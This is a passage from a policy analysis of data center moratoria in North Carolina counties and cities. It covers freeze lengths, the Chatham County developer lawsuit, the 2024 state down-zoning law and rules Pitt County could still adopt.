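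| Sells computing to outside customers, with diesel generators | Paused | Paused | Paused |
| Serves only its owner, with closed-loop cooling and no diesel | Can apply | Can apply | Paused |
| Serves only its owner, with diesel generators | Paused | Can apply | Paused |

The Gates County text, which sets no minimum size, is of the last kind. The city of Durham's freeze comes close because it exempts only small server rooms and equipment that are incidental to another use. Where a developer can apply, the project still needs all its usual permits.

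The diesel condition probably excludes more projects than the size limit does, because most data centers rely on diesel for backup power. A developer could switch to natural gas generators or batteries, at some cost. Durham County may have difficulty keeping the closed-loop condition when it writes permanent rules after the freeze. Charlotte's staff concluded that the state building code prevents the city from requiring a particular cooling system, and the same may be true for the county.

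An 80,000-square-foot building would need 6 megawatts at the density of Charlotte's two smaller projects, about 75 watts per square foot, and 14 to 32 megawatts at the density of the two hyperscale projects. At 32 megawatts, it would use as much electricity in a year as about 22,000 North Carolina households. Krop told Sound Rivers that a 100,000-square-foot building can hold 100 megawatts. At that density, an 80,000-square-foot building would need 80 megawatts. This is possible with the densest AI racks, but the density is two and a half times the highest on Charlotte's list.

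A Pitt ordinance that copied only Durham's 100,000-square-foot limit could exempt a project like the mine Compute North proposed at Belvoir, which led the county to write its data center rules. If the company's 89 shipping containers were the standard 40-foot size, the 150-megawatt mine would have covered about 28,500 square feet, less than a third of the limit. Durham's cooling condition would probably have applied to the mine, because fans would have cooled its computers with outside air.

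Pitt also has less reason to copy the exemption. It has no equivalent of Research Triangle Park on its unincorporated land, and its zoning definition already excludes facilities that are under an acre and incidental to another use. If the freeze used that definition, a drug company on the Weyerhaeuser tract could probably have its own server room, but the 80,000-square-foot project would have to wait.

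### Charlotte's study plan and the October extension

According to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council approves 150-day data center moratorium* (2026), Charlotte chose 150 days so that the council could "agree on the facts", as council member Victoria Watlington put it, before discussing policy. The plan had two 75-day halves, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Until 22 August, staff would study data centers' effects and other places' rules. From then until 5 November, they would propose any changes to the city's code and take them through a public hearing and a council vote.

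The schedule was already tight by early August. The City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Update* (2026) describes plans for a 20-member community task force meeting from 14 August to 24 September, a survey closing on 30 September and an online comment map open until 4 October. The city would then have about a month to turn the results into an ordinance, publish notice, hold a hearing and vote.

On 8 September, staff asked a council committee for up to nine more months to work on air pollution monitoring and noise limits, according to WFAE's *Charlotte could extend data center moratorium by nine months* (2026). WSOC-TV's *Committee recommends longer pause on Charlotte data center approvals* reported that the task force also wanted time to consult state agencies. The task force argued that the city should change all of its rules together, because changing them one at a time could lead to further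 freezes and leave businesses unsure what to expect. That argument is reasonable, but it means the freeze would last until the slowest part of the work is finished.

By the public hearing on 12 October, the proposed extension had grown to as much as 11 months. Residents asked the council to extend the freeze, while workers asked the council to lift it, according to Turner (2026), in *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents*. Council members said labor unions had told them the freeze was keeping union members from new work. The exempt projects, totaling more than 700 megawatts, still offered a lot of construction work, so any loss was more likely to come later, when those projects finished and fewer new ones replaced them.

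On 26 October, Charlotte's council voted unanimously to extend the freeze until 18 October 2027 at the latest. Council member Kimberly Owens said there was no other option (Turner, 2026, *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months*). If the council had let the freeze expire, developers could have applied under the old rules from 6 November.

Like Surry County's extension, Charlotte's needed both completed work and new facts to be lawful. The city did much of the promised research. It published, with the research organization World Resources Institute, a report on data centers' effects, and held six public sessions. But it had planned to propose code changes in the second half of the freeze, and when the council voted, the city still intended to hire a consultant to help write them.

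Council members also said they were waiting for the state legislature to decide on local zoning powers, state rules for data centers and a two-year statewide freeze, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). A change in state law would be a new fact, but waiting for one is a weaker reason to extend the pause, because the legislature might do nothing before October 2027.

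### Choosing between two months and 32

Surry County's first freeze, of 60 days, was too short to write and adopt new rules. Staff were to begin drafting changes in early June and show them to the commissioners on 15 June. The day after that meeting, Diaz (2026) reported in *Surry County considers 24-month data center moratorium* that the board was considering 24 months instead. In July, the commissioners approved the longer freeze and a steering committee to advise them. County attorney Howard Jones had told Public Radio East in June that a pause did not mean the county opposed data centers.

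The city of Durham also started with 60 days, but its council had intended to adopt 24 months until staff noticed that the development ordinance capped freezes at 12, according to Sound Rivers' *Unanimous vote for Durham data center moratorium* (2026). The council passed the 60-day freeze in May and extended it to a full year in June. It also removed the cap. Durham County's commissioners had to change the same ordinance before they could adopt longer freezes, INDY Week reported. Pitt County's attorneys would need to check its ordinance for a similar cap, particularly if the board later wanted a freeze of more than a year.

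Northampton County, in the northeast of the state, started with a much longer freeze. Its commissioners considered a 12-month freeze on 4 May 2026 but unanimously adopted one of 32 months after residents pressed for a longer pause and delivered a petition with about 300 signatures, according to Atwater, a reporter for North Carolina Health News. Commissioner Keedra Whitaker saw no point in adopting a one-year freeze that the board would later have to extend, and wanted to show residents that the county was listening to them.

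Residents had reasons to be distrustful. Retired judge Alfred Kwasikpui said the planning board had approved a committee in March to help write data center rules, but by mid-April the committee did not exist and officials had already drafted rules that favored developers. Commissioner Melvetta Broadnax Taylor recalled that the county had failed to do its work during an earlier freeze on solar projects. The board promised an advisory committee that would include residents.

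Whitaker's reasons make political sense but are weak legally, because a wish to rebuild trust does not explain why the county needs 32 months to write its rules. A 12-month freeze would have required Northampton to show that it had done the promised work before it could extend the freeze. Under the 32-month freeze, it might not have to account for its progress until January 2029, and its record on solar suggests that a deadline would help.

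A Durham petition on Action Network, a site for organizing campaigns, also cites the 32-month figure and describes it as the longest freeze the state allows. The moratorium statute contains no such limit.

| Place | Freeze adopted in 2026 | Expected end | Main reason for the length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City of Durham | 60 days, then a year | May 2027 | A local cap on freezes |
| Durham County | Nine months | May 2027 | To match the city and write new rules |
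| Charlotte | 150 days, then about 11 more months | By 18 October 2027 | Unfinished study, and waiting for the state |
| Surry County | 60 days, then two years | Mid-2028 | More research |
| Northampton County | 32 months | January 2029 | Residents' distrust of a shorter freeze |

The public has mostly pushed for longer freezes. *Guilford County delays data center moratorium* (Laissle, 2026) reports that in October the county's commissioners held off on a proposed six-month freeze after residents argued that it was too short. Pitt's commissioners could easily hear the same argument about their proposed one-year freeze.

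A year should be enough for Pitt if its staff start promptly. Durham County, which had no data center category to start from, expected to have a draft by December 2026, begin the adoption process in January and finish by May. Pitt already has a definition, a quarter-mile distance rule and a noise-study requirement, so it mainly has to fill gaps and correct the conflict over its industrial districts. It may also be able to borrow wording from the regional model ordinance that Durham's planners are working on with other local governments.

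## Chatham and Forsyth: a developer's lawsuit and a refused freeze

A county can lose in court over a project already under way, even if a year is a reasonable length for a freeze. Chatham County, west of Raleigh, adopted a 12-month freeze in February 2026, and a state judge later exempted the developer of a 750-megawatt project from it. Forsyth County, which includes Winston-Salem, rejected a freeze around the end of September after its attorney warned of legal challenges.

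### The project Chatham's freeze stopped

The developer, ECO TIP West, owns an industrial park of more than 400 acres near Moncure. Like the Weyerhaeuser tract in Pitt County, the park is part of a megasite that the county rezoned to attract large employers. The planned data center, which would include cryptocurrency mining, would need five times as much power as the mine proposed at Belvoir.

ECO TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), which the company filed on 23 April, is the fullest account of the dispute. It gives only the company's side, but it quotes permits, emails and meeting recordings that the county could easily check.

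Chatham's zoning allowed data processing by right on heavy industrial land with public water and sewer. In October 2025, Duke Energy would not keep the project in its queue for power without confirmation of this. On 29 October, the company's attorney told the county that the project would lose its place without a letter by 5:30 that afternoon, and the county issued a "Zoning Interpretation" the same day. On 30 October, after the water utility confirmed that it could serve the site, the planning director wrote that the zoning allowed the use by right.

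Less than three months later, on 20 January 2026, the commissioners added a freeze to their agenda at the start of a meeting. When they asked whether it carried legal risk, county manager Bryan Thompson said it did only if there were active applications or projects it could affect, and added, "We don't have that presently." According to the company, Thompson had known about its project since a phone call in October. He may have meant only that nobody had filed a site plan for a data center; the company filed its plan in February. But *North Carolina Moratoria* gives interest in the same site as the reason for the freeze.

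Thompson suggested six to eight months, but the commissioners agreed on a year. At the hearing on 11 February, twelve people spoke for the freeze and four against, and the board adopted it unanimously. Chatham County (2026) announced that the freeze would last until 11 February 2027 or until new zoning rules were in place, whichever came first. Board chair Amanda Robertson said the county needed time to "properly investigate and plan ahead."

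The company asked for an exemption at the hearing and again in a letter on 2 March. Two weeks later, the county attorney replied that the planning department had found that the project was not exempt, but gave no reason.

### What the company claimed

The lawsuit makes nine claims. Some challenge the whole freeze, and others would help only this project. Several depend on vested rights, which let an owner finish a project under the rules in effect when the owner got approval or spent money on it.

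| Claim | The company's argument | Result if it wins | Available to an owner with no project? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid freeze | The ordinance lacks statements that state law requires | The freeze ends for everyone | Yes |
| Down-zoning | The county began removing a permitted use without the owners' consent | The freeze ends for everyone | Possibly |
| Statutory vested rights | The October zoning document was a development permit | The project keeps the old rules | No |
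| Common-law vested rights | The company spent over $11 million in reliance on valid approvals | The project keeps the old rules | No |
| Exemption from the freeze | The same spending meets an exemption in the moratorium law | The project can proceed during the freeze | No |
| Permit choice | The company filed a site plan before the vote | The county must process the plan under the old rules | No |
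| Due process | The county arbitrarily interfered with property rights | The county pays damages | Unlikely |
| Attorney's fees (two claims) | The county broke clear state law and violated constitutional rights | The county pays the company's legal costs | Only with another successful claim |

The company's best argument against the whole freeze is about alternatives, which state law requires a county to discuss. According to the complaint, Chatham's ordinance names none and mentions only an unsuccessful search for them. The Gates County text at least names two and gives a reason for rejecting them.

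The company also makes a much weaker argument that the ordinance froze "new zoning regulations" instead of development approvals, which are all that state law lets a county pause. But the ordinance's full sentence, which the complaint quotes later, mentions new regulations only as an event that would end the freeze early. A separate section applies the freeze to all development approvals. The company can still argue that the ordinance is confusing, because it also refers to "permitting" and the "use" of property. In *Schooldev East v. Town of Wake Forest* (2024), the state supreme court confirmed that courts should read ambiguous land-use rules in favor of the landowner.

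The company also argues that the county can't use electricity and water use to justify a freeze, because it has no power to regulate either. According to the complaint, the ordinance gives no other reasons, but *North Carolina Moratoria* also lists noise, pollution and electronic waste among the county's findings. Those would give the freeze a firmer basis, since zoning can deal with noise through distance rules and sound limits.

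Staff planned to spend four months of the freeze on study and six to eight months on changing the zoning text, or 10 to 12 months in all. The company says the county could change the text in less than 90 days. That may be true of the formal steps, but 90 days would leave little time to work out what the new rules should be. The company also alleged that the planning board could not agree where to start. Chatham County's *Data Center Moratorium* page has since listed the first part of a staff report, so the county did at least some of the research.

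The down-zoning claim is harder to assess. State law forbids a county to "initiate" a zoning change that removes permitted uses without the owners' written consent, and the company says the freeze did that. If a court agreed, counties could hardly ever use a freeze to write stricter zoning rules, although the legislators who wrote the moratorium law plainly expected counties to write new rules during a freeze. A court could avoid that result by waiting to see what rules the county proposed.

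### Whether the project had vested rights

The October letter helps the company only if it counts as a development permit. State law defines a development permit as a written approval that a developer needs before starting work, and lists zoning permits as an example. The company points out that the letter had a permit number and that nobody appealed it within 30 days. The county could respond that the company asked for the letter to satisfy Duke Energy, and that an answer to a zoning question does not authorize anyone to build.

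The county could argue that the company spent much of the $11.3 million preparing land for any industrial buyer. Nearly all of the permits listed in the complaint date from 2022 and 2023, and they cover demolishing an old industrial plant, grading the land, and adding roads, water lines and sewer lines. Duke did not finish its study of the data center's power needs until January 2025. The company says it began the data center project in 2022 and that state law counts demolition and grading as development.

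The permit choice claim rests on a site plan that the company submitted at 3:09 p.m. on 11 February, hours before the vote. County staff had told the company to send the plan to an advisory commission that reviews the appearance of projects. A week later, staff took it off the commission's agenda because of the freeze. The company argues that the permit choice law let it continue immediately under the old rules. But the moratorium law gives an applicant that choice "when permit processing resumes," which implies a wait. The company also admits that the zoning ordinance did not require the commission's review, so it is doubtful that the site plan was an application for a required permit.

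State courts have protected applicants from freezes before. *2007 North Carolina Land Use Litigation* (Owens, 2008) lists *Robins v. Town of Hillsborough* as a state supreme court case on vested rights and moratoria. Hillsborough had paused and then banned asphalt plants while an application for one was pending. The court held that the town had to decide the application under the rules in effect when the applicant filed it.

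### The ruling

Chatham County had not filed a response in court when North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) appeared in May. By mid-September, a judge had exempted the company from the freeze, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. It is unclear what the county argued, which claims the judge accepted, or whether the county has appealed.

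An exemption would leave the freeze in force for other developers until February 2027. Law360, a legal news service, also said the judge "rejected" the moratorium, which could mean the judge struck down the whole ordinance. An exemption seems more likely, since a developer wouldn't need one if the ordinance were void.

State law requires a county to pay a developer's reasonable attorney's fees if a court finds that the county violated the vested rights or permit choice laws. The company also asked for damages under federal civil rights law. Duke did not expect to supply power to the site until between 2028 and 2030, so the county could argue that a freeze ending in early 2027 did limited harm. The company could reply that it needed the time before then to build.

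The dispute does not seem to have made Chatham's leaders less interested in freezes. *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Robertson and environmental activists called on Governor Josh Stein on 28 October to impose a statewide freeze. The organizers listed Forsyth among five counties that had already made the same call. Forsyth's commissioners had refused a local freeze only a month earlier, so the list probably counts campaign events rather than votes by county boards.

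Developers' lawsuits have had different results in other states. Hill County, Texas, repealed its freeze two weeks after adopting it, when a developer sued for $100 million, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The county replaced the freeze with a checklist for developers, which its top elected official thought was legally safer. In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a developer's challenge partly because the developer had described its property interest inconsistently, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The developer can file again. Neither case is much help in predicting how a North Carolina court would rule, because Texas counties have much less power over land use than North Carolina counties, and the Tennessee dismissal depended on how the developer had presented its case.

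### Forsyth's refusal and counties with no project

*Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (Laissle, 2026) reports that the proposal failed after the county attorney raised concerns about legal challenges. It is unclear how each commissioner voted, which challenges the attorney expected, or how supporters of the freeze replied. The attorney may well have had Chatham in mind, because the ruling there was at most a few months old. Forsyth also controlled zoning for a proposed data center in Rural Hall, so at least one developer could have had a reason to sue.

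A county with no pending project faces much less legal risk, because nobody there can claim vested rights, an exemption or permit choice. An owner of industrial land could still argue that the freeze was invalid, but would have little money at stake and might struggle to show any harm. The county can reduce that risk by including specific alternatives in the ordinance and a reason for each month of the schedule.

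It is unclear whether Pitt County has a pending project. Weston's report attributed the October vote to fear of projects that might come. But in Chatham, the manager told the commissioners that the county had no active projects even though the planning department had confirmed the zoning for one in writing. Pitt's planners could also be unaware of a project. In 2021, they did not know that Compute North had been talking to Greenville Utilities about power for its mine.

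Pitt's staff would therefore need to look beyond pending applications before the hearing. They could search for zoning letters, grading permits and driveway permits on large industrial tracts, and ask the utilities and the economic development office about data center inquiries. Greenville Utilities might not be able to name a company, but it could say whether anyone had asked for an unusually large amount of power.

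The conflict in Pitt's zoning ordinance over industrial land makes this more urgent. If staff relied on the table of permitted uses and issued a zoning permit before the freeze, the developer would have a stronger claim than ECO TIP West, because the law lists zoning permits as development permits. Even a letter confirming the zoning could lead to the same dispute as in Chatham.

The ordinance could also specify who decides exemption requests and require written reasons. ECO TIP West argued that Chatham's planning department had no authority to turn it down. A reasoned decision by an official with the authority to make it might settle a weak claim before it reached court, though it would not defeat a valid one.

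### Rural Hall's agreement with a developer

A local government can also bargain with a developer instead of trying to block the project. Rural Hall's council had opposed a proposed data center but voted in June 2026 to support it after the developer made new commitments, according to *Rural Hall drops opposition to proposed data center* (Laissle, 2026). It is unclear what the developer promised or whether the promises are binding.

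The town's resolution could not make the developer's promises binding. Rural Hall has no zoning of its own, so it can't refuse a permit or fine the owner if the developer breaks a promise. It could sue over a signed contract, but only if the contract set out specific obligations. Forsyth County could make the promises enforceable by including them as conditions of a rezoning. Under North Carolina law, the developer has to agree to such conditions in writing, and they then apply to later owners too.

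That matters because the company that makes a promise may not be the one that runs the data center. In Chatham, ECO TIP West's attorney asked for the zoning letter on behalf of a buyer for the land. A developer might, for example, promise a town that noise at the nearest house will stay below 55 decibels, then sell the site. The new owner can probably ignore the promise if it appears only in a letter to the town, but the county can enforce it if it is a condition of the rezoning.

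Pitt's commissioners have more bargaining power than Rural Hall's council. Where the county requires conditional zoning, a developer needs their approval and has good reason to accept strict conditions. The commissioners can't promise approval in exchange, because North Carolina courts do not let a board commit itself to a rezoning before the hearing. Where zoning allows data centers by right, the developer has little reason to offer anything. A freeze would give the county more bargaining power there, but only until it expired.

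### Stokes County's voided rezoning

Stokes County refused a freeze even though residents had already sued it for approving a data center. In January 2026, its commissioners voted three to two to rezone 1,844 acres for the project, on land that includes or borders farms, homes and the burial grounds of Native American and enslaved people, according to Inside Climate News' *In N.C., Stokes County Approves a Data Center Rezoning*. A related text amendment opened more than a dozen other mostly rural sites to data centers.

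Thirteen residents and four nonprofits sued. In April, the commissioners voided both decisions and admitted that the county had not given the notice state law requires, Development Docket (2026) reported. The plaintiffs wanted a freeze of at least a year before the county considered a new application. The planning board recommended six months, but the commissioners rejected that in July (Diaz, 2026, *Stokes commission rejects six-month data center moratorium*).

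Their reasons are unclear. Some of them may still have wanted the project. A freeze would also have added little on that land, because the developer again needed a rezoning, which the commissioners could refuse. It is unclear whether they have voted on the project again since April.

Pitt could make the same mistake as Stokes. A one-year freeze must follow the same notice procedure as a zoning change, so a missed newspaper notice could give a developer grounds to challenge it, even if the county had good reasons for the freeze and no project was pending.

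## Pasquotank and Chowan: what rules a county may adopt after a freeze

Two northeastern counties, Pasquotank and Chowan, adopted one-year freezes a week apart in November 2026. Pasquotank's commissioners acted after their staff warned that a permanent ban would probably fail in court. Chowan's zoning ordinance did not mention data centers. Both counties must now write permanent rules that comply with a 2024 state law, which stops local governments from making many zoning rules stricter without landowners' consent. The same law would apply to Pitt County after a freeze.

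### Pasquotank's ban and the freeze behind it

On 16 November, Pasquotank's commissioners adopted a new development ordinance that prohibits data centers. Later in the same meeting, they adopted a freeze because staff doubted that the prohibition would hold up. The freeze covers data centers, cryptocurrency mines and related uses on unincorporated land. It ends on 16 November 2027, or earlier if the county adopts rules for these uses.

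County manager Sparty Hammett told the board that the ban was "the most politically appealing" choice but not the best way to protect the county, Layton reported. Hammett relied on Adam Lovelady of the School of Government, who had told county officials that the answer to whether they could simply ban data centers was "likely no." Hammett said state law lets a county control the location, size and design of buildings but not prohibit a whole category of development. He added that an indefinite ban might violate the federal and state constitutions, which require zoning to be reasonable and to leave owners a reasonable opportunity to use their land.

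The constitutional argument seems weaker, because an owner who can't build a data center can usually still farm the land or build something else on it. The 2024 law is a more direct threat to the ban, because it voids changes that take away a permitted use without the owners' consent. The ban made such a change if Pasquotank's old ordinance allowed data centers on any land, but it is unclear whether it did.

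The freeze gives the county some protection if a court strikes down the ban, because a developer would still have to wait for new rules. But it replaced a freeze adopted on 18 May, so the two together could last 18 months. A challenger could argue that the second freeze is an extension, which requires new facts. Pasquotank has a fairly good answer because Lovelady published an analysis of data center zoning on 16 September, after staff had drafted the ban.

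Residents disagreed about whether the pause went too far or not far enough. Some pointed to the tax revenue a data center could bring. Others worried about electricity, water, noise, the environment and the removal of buildings and equipment after a data center closes. The state utilities commission is considering a standard rate for very large customers, which would do more about electric bills than any county rule.

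### Chowan's three-to-two vote

Chowan's commissioners adopted their freeze on 23 November (Layton, 2026, *Chowan commissioners approve one-year moratorium on data centers*). Ron Cummings, Larry McLaughlin and Alton Lane voted for it, and chairman Bob Kirby and Tony Shaffer against. The board had argued over whether a year was too long and whether the freeze could get the county sued.

A lawsuit like the one in Chatham seems unlikely in Chowan. Nobody had proposed a data center there when the board discussed the subject in September (Layton, 2026, *Chowan County commissioners weigh pros and cons of data centers*). Ed Stiver, a resident who has worked in information technology for 30 years, told the November hearing that the county had no high-voltage power lines, natural gas pipeline or robust fiber network. He estimated that a developer would need about 100 miles of new transmission line.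 The lack of proposals and infrastructure also makes the freeze less urgent.

County planner Robert Daniel gave a better reason for it. When an ordinance doesn't list a use, staff have to fit it into an existing category or declare it unlike anything in the ordinance, and Daniel thought both were risky. If staff treated a data center as a warehouse, for example, they might have to approve it with no rules on fan noise. If they refused it, the developer could sue, so Chowan could end up in court even without a freeze.

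Chowan also has a good case for taking a year, because it is starting from scratch. Its schedule allows four months for study, followed by drafting, workshops and planning board meetings, with a final vote in the last two months.

Shaffer had argued in September that a county could manage data centers successfully, citing Loudoun County, Virginia. Stiver, who was not firmly for or against data centers, responded to hopes of a tax windfall by saying that North Carolina taxes the equipment at a much lower rate than Loudoun does. At that rate, an identical data center would bring Chowan much less revenue.

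Chowan County's freeze does not apply in Edenton, the county seat, or in its extraterritorial jurisdiction. Edenton's council unanimously adopted its own 60-day freeze on 10 November and may extend it while the town and county work on regulations together, according to Albemarle Observer's *Edenton approves data center moratorium as residents call for stronger safeguards* (2026). If both adopt similar rules, a developer will gain little by choosing a site just across the town's boundary. Pitt County and Greenville could coordinate their rules in the same way.

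### What counts as down-zoning

Planners normally use "down-zoning" to mean moving land into a less intensive district, such as from industrial to residential. North Carolina's definition is much broader. State law already required the landowner's consent to a down-zoning unless the local government initiated it. Session Law 2024-57, a disaster recovery act, removed that exception on 11 December 2024 and voided down-zonings adopted after 14 June of that year.

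Under the law, a zoning change is a down-zoning if it does any of the following:

- reduces the density of development allowed on the land
- reduces the uses permitted on the land
- creates a nonconformity outside a residential district, meaning that an existing use, lot, building or site feature no longer meets the rules

Every owner whose land is subject to the change must consent in writing. If 40 people own land in an industrial district and 39 agree to remove a use from it, the county still can't enforce the change against the whole district.

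*Limits on "Down-Zoning"* (Lovelady 2024) explains that the wording leaves a lot unsettled. One problem is how to count uses. Suppose a district allows 30 uses, and the county deletes data centers but adds two others, for a total of 31. A court could find a down-zoning because the owner lost a use, or find none because the total went up.

It is also unclear whether a county "reduces" a use by keeping it but requiring a special use permit. Setbacks raise a similar question about density, because a wider setback leaves less room to build. On a square 50-acre site, a 50-foot setback leaves about 43 acres for buildings and equipment, while a 300-foot setback leaves fewer than 18. Lovelady thinks a wider setback could count as a reduction in density.

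A county has a little more freedom with vacant land. A new standard can't make a building nonconforming if none exists, so a noise or landscaping rule for future data centers may be lawful there even if it would cause legal trouble for an existing one. But Lovelady warns that rules for new kinds of land use, including cryptocurrency mines, usually restrict uses and add standards, so they will probably be down-zonings.

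### How far the restriction reaches

Lawyers disagree about how much power the law leaves counties. An article in the National Law Review says that owners have in effect acquired a vested right in their existing zoning, which a local government can't change at will. On this strict reading, a county needs the signature of every affected owner to tighten its data center rules.

The School of Government's lawyers think counties have more freedom to adopt rules outside the zoning ordinance. In *Planning and Zoning Law Bulletin No. 36*, Joyce, Lovelady and Morris (2026) point out that the ban on down-zoning applies to amendments to "zoning regulations," which state law defines as regulations authorized by one article of the planning statute. A county adopts its subdivision rules under a different article, so a change to them can't be a down-zoning. Lovelady was less certain in 2024 because the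 definition of down-zoning also mentions uses listed in a "land development regulation." The narrower reading is still better, since the sentence that imposes the ban refers only to zoning.

Joyce and colleagues also note that the legal definition of a rezoning excludes repealing a county's entire zoning map and adopting a new one. A county might try to use this exclusion to adopt stricter rules, as Pasquotank could argue it did with its new ordinance. That would be risky because the restriction covers changes to zoning text as well as maps. The town of Mills River also obtained a special exemption from the legislature before adopting its own new ordinance, which it probably wouldn't have needed if replacing the old one were legally safe.

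The law's supporters think careful drafting can solve some of these problems. Carolina Journal's *New NC law protects property rights by limiting local down-zoning*, an opinion article, suggests adding a clause to a rezoning that exempts any property where it would create a nonconformity. That would protect an existing factory while the new rules applied to vacant land. The clause would not help a county remove a permitted use, because that is a separate kind of down-zoning. Another opinion article there, *NC's down-zoning ban*, argues that the law has gone well beyond curbing abuse and that small towns have suffered most.

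### Rules that other places have adopted

Henderson County, in the western mountains, paused cryptocurrency mines for 60 days on 1 May 2023, then adopted permanent rules that require a special use permit and limit noise and operations, according to *North Carolina Moratoria*. A mine must also be at least two miles from any home, residential zone, school, church, park, library, day care center or nursing facility, the Hendersonville Lightning reported. A dozen more restrictions apply.

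Two miles is a very long distance for a zoning rule. A circle with that radius around a single house covers about 12.6 square miles, more than twice the area of the Weyerhaeuser megasite in Pitt. In a county with houses along most roads, the rule comes close to a ban, and a landowner could challenge it on that ground.

County commissioner Bill Lapsley said the board might look at applying these rules, and others, to all data centers. The board adopted the existing rules before June 2024, so the down-zoning law does not affect them, but an extension would have to comply with it. If Henderson currently allows data centers on some land, a two-mile rule could bar them from nearly all of it. The county's rules also wouldn't determine what happens at the former Coats America site, which prompted the discussion, because the site is in Laurel Park's extraterritorial jurisdiction, where the town's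 zoning applies.

Other counties went further and adopted bans. McDowell County ended its freeze in January 2024 by prohibiting new cryptocurrency mines, except for residential mining. Clay County prohibited commercial data centers in January 2026, including any with a peak demand of 2 megawatts or more. No developer appears to have challenged either ban in court. Clay's ban is a separate ordinance, which might help it avoid the down-zoning law, but Hammett's argument that counties can't prohibit an entire category of development would still apply.

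Leland, a town near Wilmington, took a safer approach before anyone had proposed a data center there. WilmingtonBiz (2026) reported that the town added data centers to its ordinance as a permitted use, but only in the district that covers Leland Innovation Park and only through conditional zoning. Adding a use is much easier to defend than removing one. The approach could still fail if an owner elsewhere in town showed that the old rules already allowed data centers under a broader category, such as offices or warehouses.

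A county can also write permanent rules without a freeze. In October 2026, Davidson County's commissioners rejected a moratorium but adopted stricter data center rules (Laissle, 2026, *Davidson County adopts stricter data center rules, rejects moratorium*). New rules take effect sooner this way, but any developer who files before the final vote can choose the old ones.

### Whether Pitt could delete its data center entry

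Pitt officials do not appear to have said how they interpret the down-zoning law, so the answers here are inferred from the School of Government's guidance and the county's ordinance. They assume that the entry for large data centers, added in 2021 for Compute North, has not changed since the November 2025 revision.

Pitt County adopted its most important restrictions on data centers in 2022, well before the law's cutoff. It removed data centers from the rural residential district and introduced conditional zoning for them. The county can keep both changes, though it might not be able to adopt them now.

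Removing data centers from the uses allowed in the two industrial districts would probably be a down-zoning. The table of permitted uses lets owners there build one with a staff permit if they meet the standards, so the change would take away a use they arguably have. The county would need written consent from every owner in both districts.

In the rural agricultural district and the two commercial districts, however, an owner can't build a data center until the commissioners approve a conditional rezoning, so the county could argue that data centers are not yet a permitted use there. The owner could reply that data centers appear in a table of permitted uses and that deleting them from it would remove the chance to apply. The county has the better argument, but a court might disagree, given Lovelady's doubts about uses that need a special permit.

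Deletion would also gain the county little in those three districts, because the commissioners can already refuse each project. Forsyth County's commissioners rejected a rezoning for a data center near Rural Hall in July 2026, but county staff then reported that many nonresidential districts already allowed data centers by right and that the down-zoning law limited some new restrictions (Montgomery, 2026, *After rejecting one data center, Forsyth County confronts a harder question*). Pitt has the same problem on its industrial land.

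The county could try to resolve the conflict by changing the table to require conditional zoning in the industrial districts, as its written standards already do. If those standards control, the change only corrects a clerical error and owners lose no rights. If the table controls, the change requires a vote for a use that is now allowed by right, which an owner would call a down-zoning. The freeze would give Pitt County time to make the change, but it wouldn't remove the need for owners' consent to a down-zoning.

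The county might be able to get consent on the megasite, at least while Weyerhaeuser owns all of it. The company could agree in writing to a rezoning that kept its industrial uses but required a vote on any data center. It might agree if it wanted to attract manufacturers, or refuse because a data center developer might pay more for the land. If it sold the tract in pieces, the county would need each new owner's consent to rezone that owner's piece.

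### What Pitt could still tighten

Pitt County has much more freedom to regulate how a data center operates than to decide whether an owner may build one. The risks below are estimates because no court appears to have applied the 2024 law to data center standards.

| Possible change | Risk that it is a down-zoning | Other limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer distance from homes or wider setbacks | Moderate to high | An extreme distance could amount to a ban |
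| Lower noise limits in the county's noise ordinance | Low | The limits would probably have to cover other noisy businesses too |
| Set hours for testing generators | Low | The state, not the county, issues air-quality permits |
| A required type of cooling | Low to moderate | The state building code may prevent it |
| A bond to pay for decommissioning | Low | The amount would have to be reasonable |
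| Notice to more neighbors | Very low | Mailing costs |

Stiver asked Chowan for a 1,000-foot setback from homes, but Pitt's quarter-mile rule already requires 1,320 feet. Doubling Pitt's distance to half a mile would quadruple the area off limits around each house, from about 126 acres to 503. The megasite might still have room for a data center, but most smaller tracts would not. An owner of one of those tracts could argue that the county had effectively banned data centers.

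Noise is the safest subject for stricter rules. Pitt's noise ordinance appears to be separate from its zoning, so lower nighttime limits would probably fall outside the down-zoning law. Such limits could also apply to a data center already operating. The county could set hours for testing generators in the same ordinance. At Chowan's hearing, Mike Wolfe said he expected large diesels all starting at once to sound worse than the firing range Chowan had once fought over.

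Water is harder for a county to control. Stiver wanted a ban on open-loop cooling, but Charlotte's staff had concluded that the building code doesn't let a city require a particular cooling system. A utility may have more influence because it sets terms for service. Wolfe said that an open system evaporates about 80 percent of its water and sends the rest to a sewage plant, which is close to what physics predicts for evaporative cooling. If a data center used 780,000 gallons a day, about 156,000 would go to the sewer, and Greenville Utilities could set conditions on accepting it. Pasquotank also plans to update its stormwater ordinance for large developments, and that kind of rule can be separate from zoning.

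Pitt's rule on idle equipment can leave the landowner responsible for removing it, which may be little help if the landowner can't afford the work. Stiver suggested a surety bond for 125 percent of the removal cost, so a site that would cost $4 million to clear would need a $5 million bond. Compute North's 2022 bankruptcy is a good argument for one. A bond doesn't reduce density or remove a use, although requiring one from an existing data center could create a nonconformity.

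Better notice would address the main complaint from Belvoir, where the county mailed notices only to owners within 500 feet. Central Pines points local governments to Chandler, Arizona, which requires a sound study before construction, as Pitt already does, and sets out how a developer must communicate with the public. Lisa Laws, another speaker in Chowan, objected that residents there had learned of earlier development prospects only afterward because of nondisclosure agreements. Pitt's commissioners could limit their staff's use of such agreements without changing the zoning ordinance.

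### State measures in 2026

The legislature made land-use disputes riskier for counties in its 2026 budget, Session Law 2026-41, which Governor Stein signed on 7 July. A summary by the law firm Poyner Spruill lists no change to the down-zoning restriction, and Pasquotank's staff still treated it as binding in November. But the budget changed how owners and developers can fight zoning decisions:

- They can go directly to court without first appealing to a local board.
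- They have three years instead of one to challenge the text of an ordinance or the way a county adopted it.
- Trade associations can sue on behalf of members who own land or want to build.
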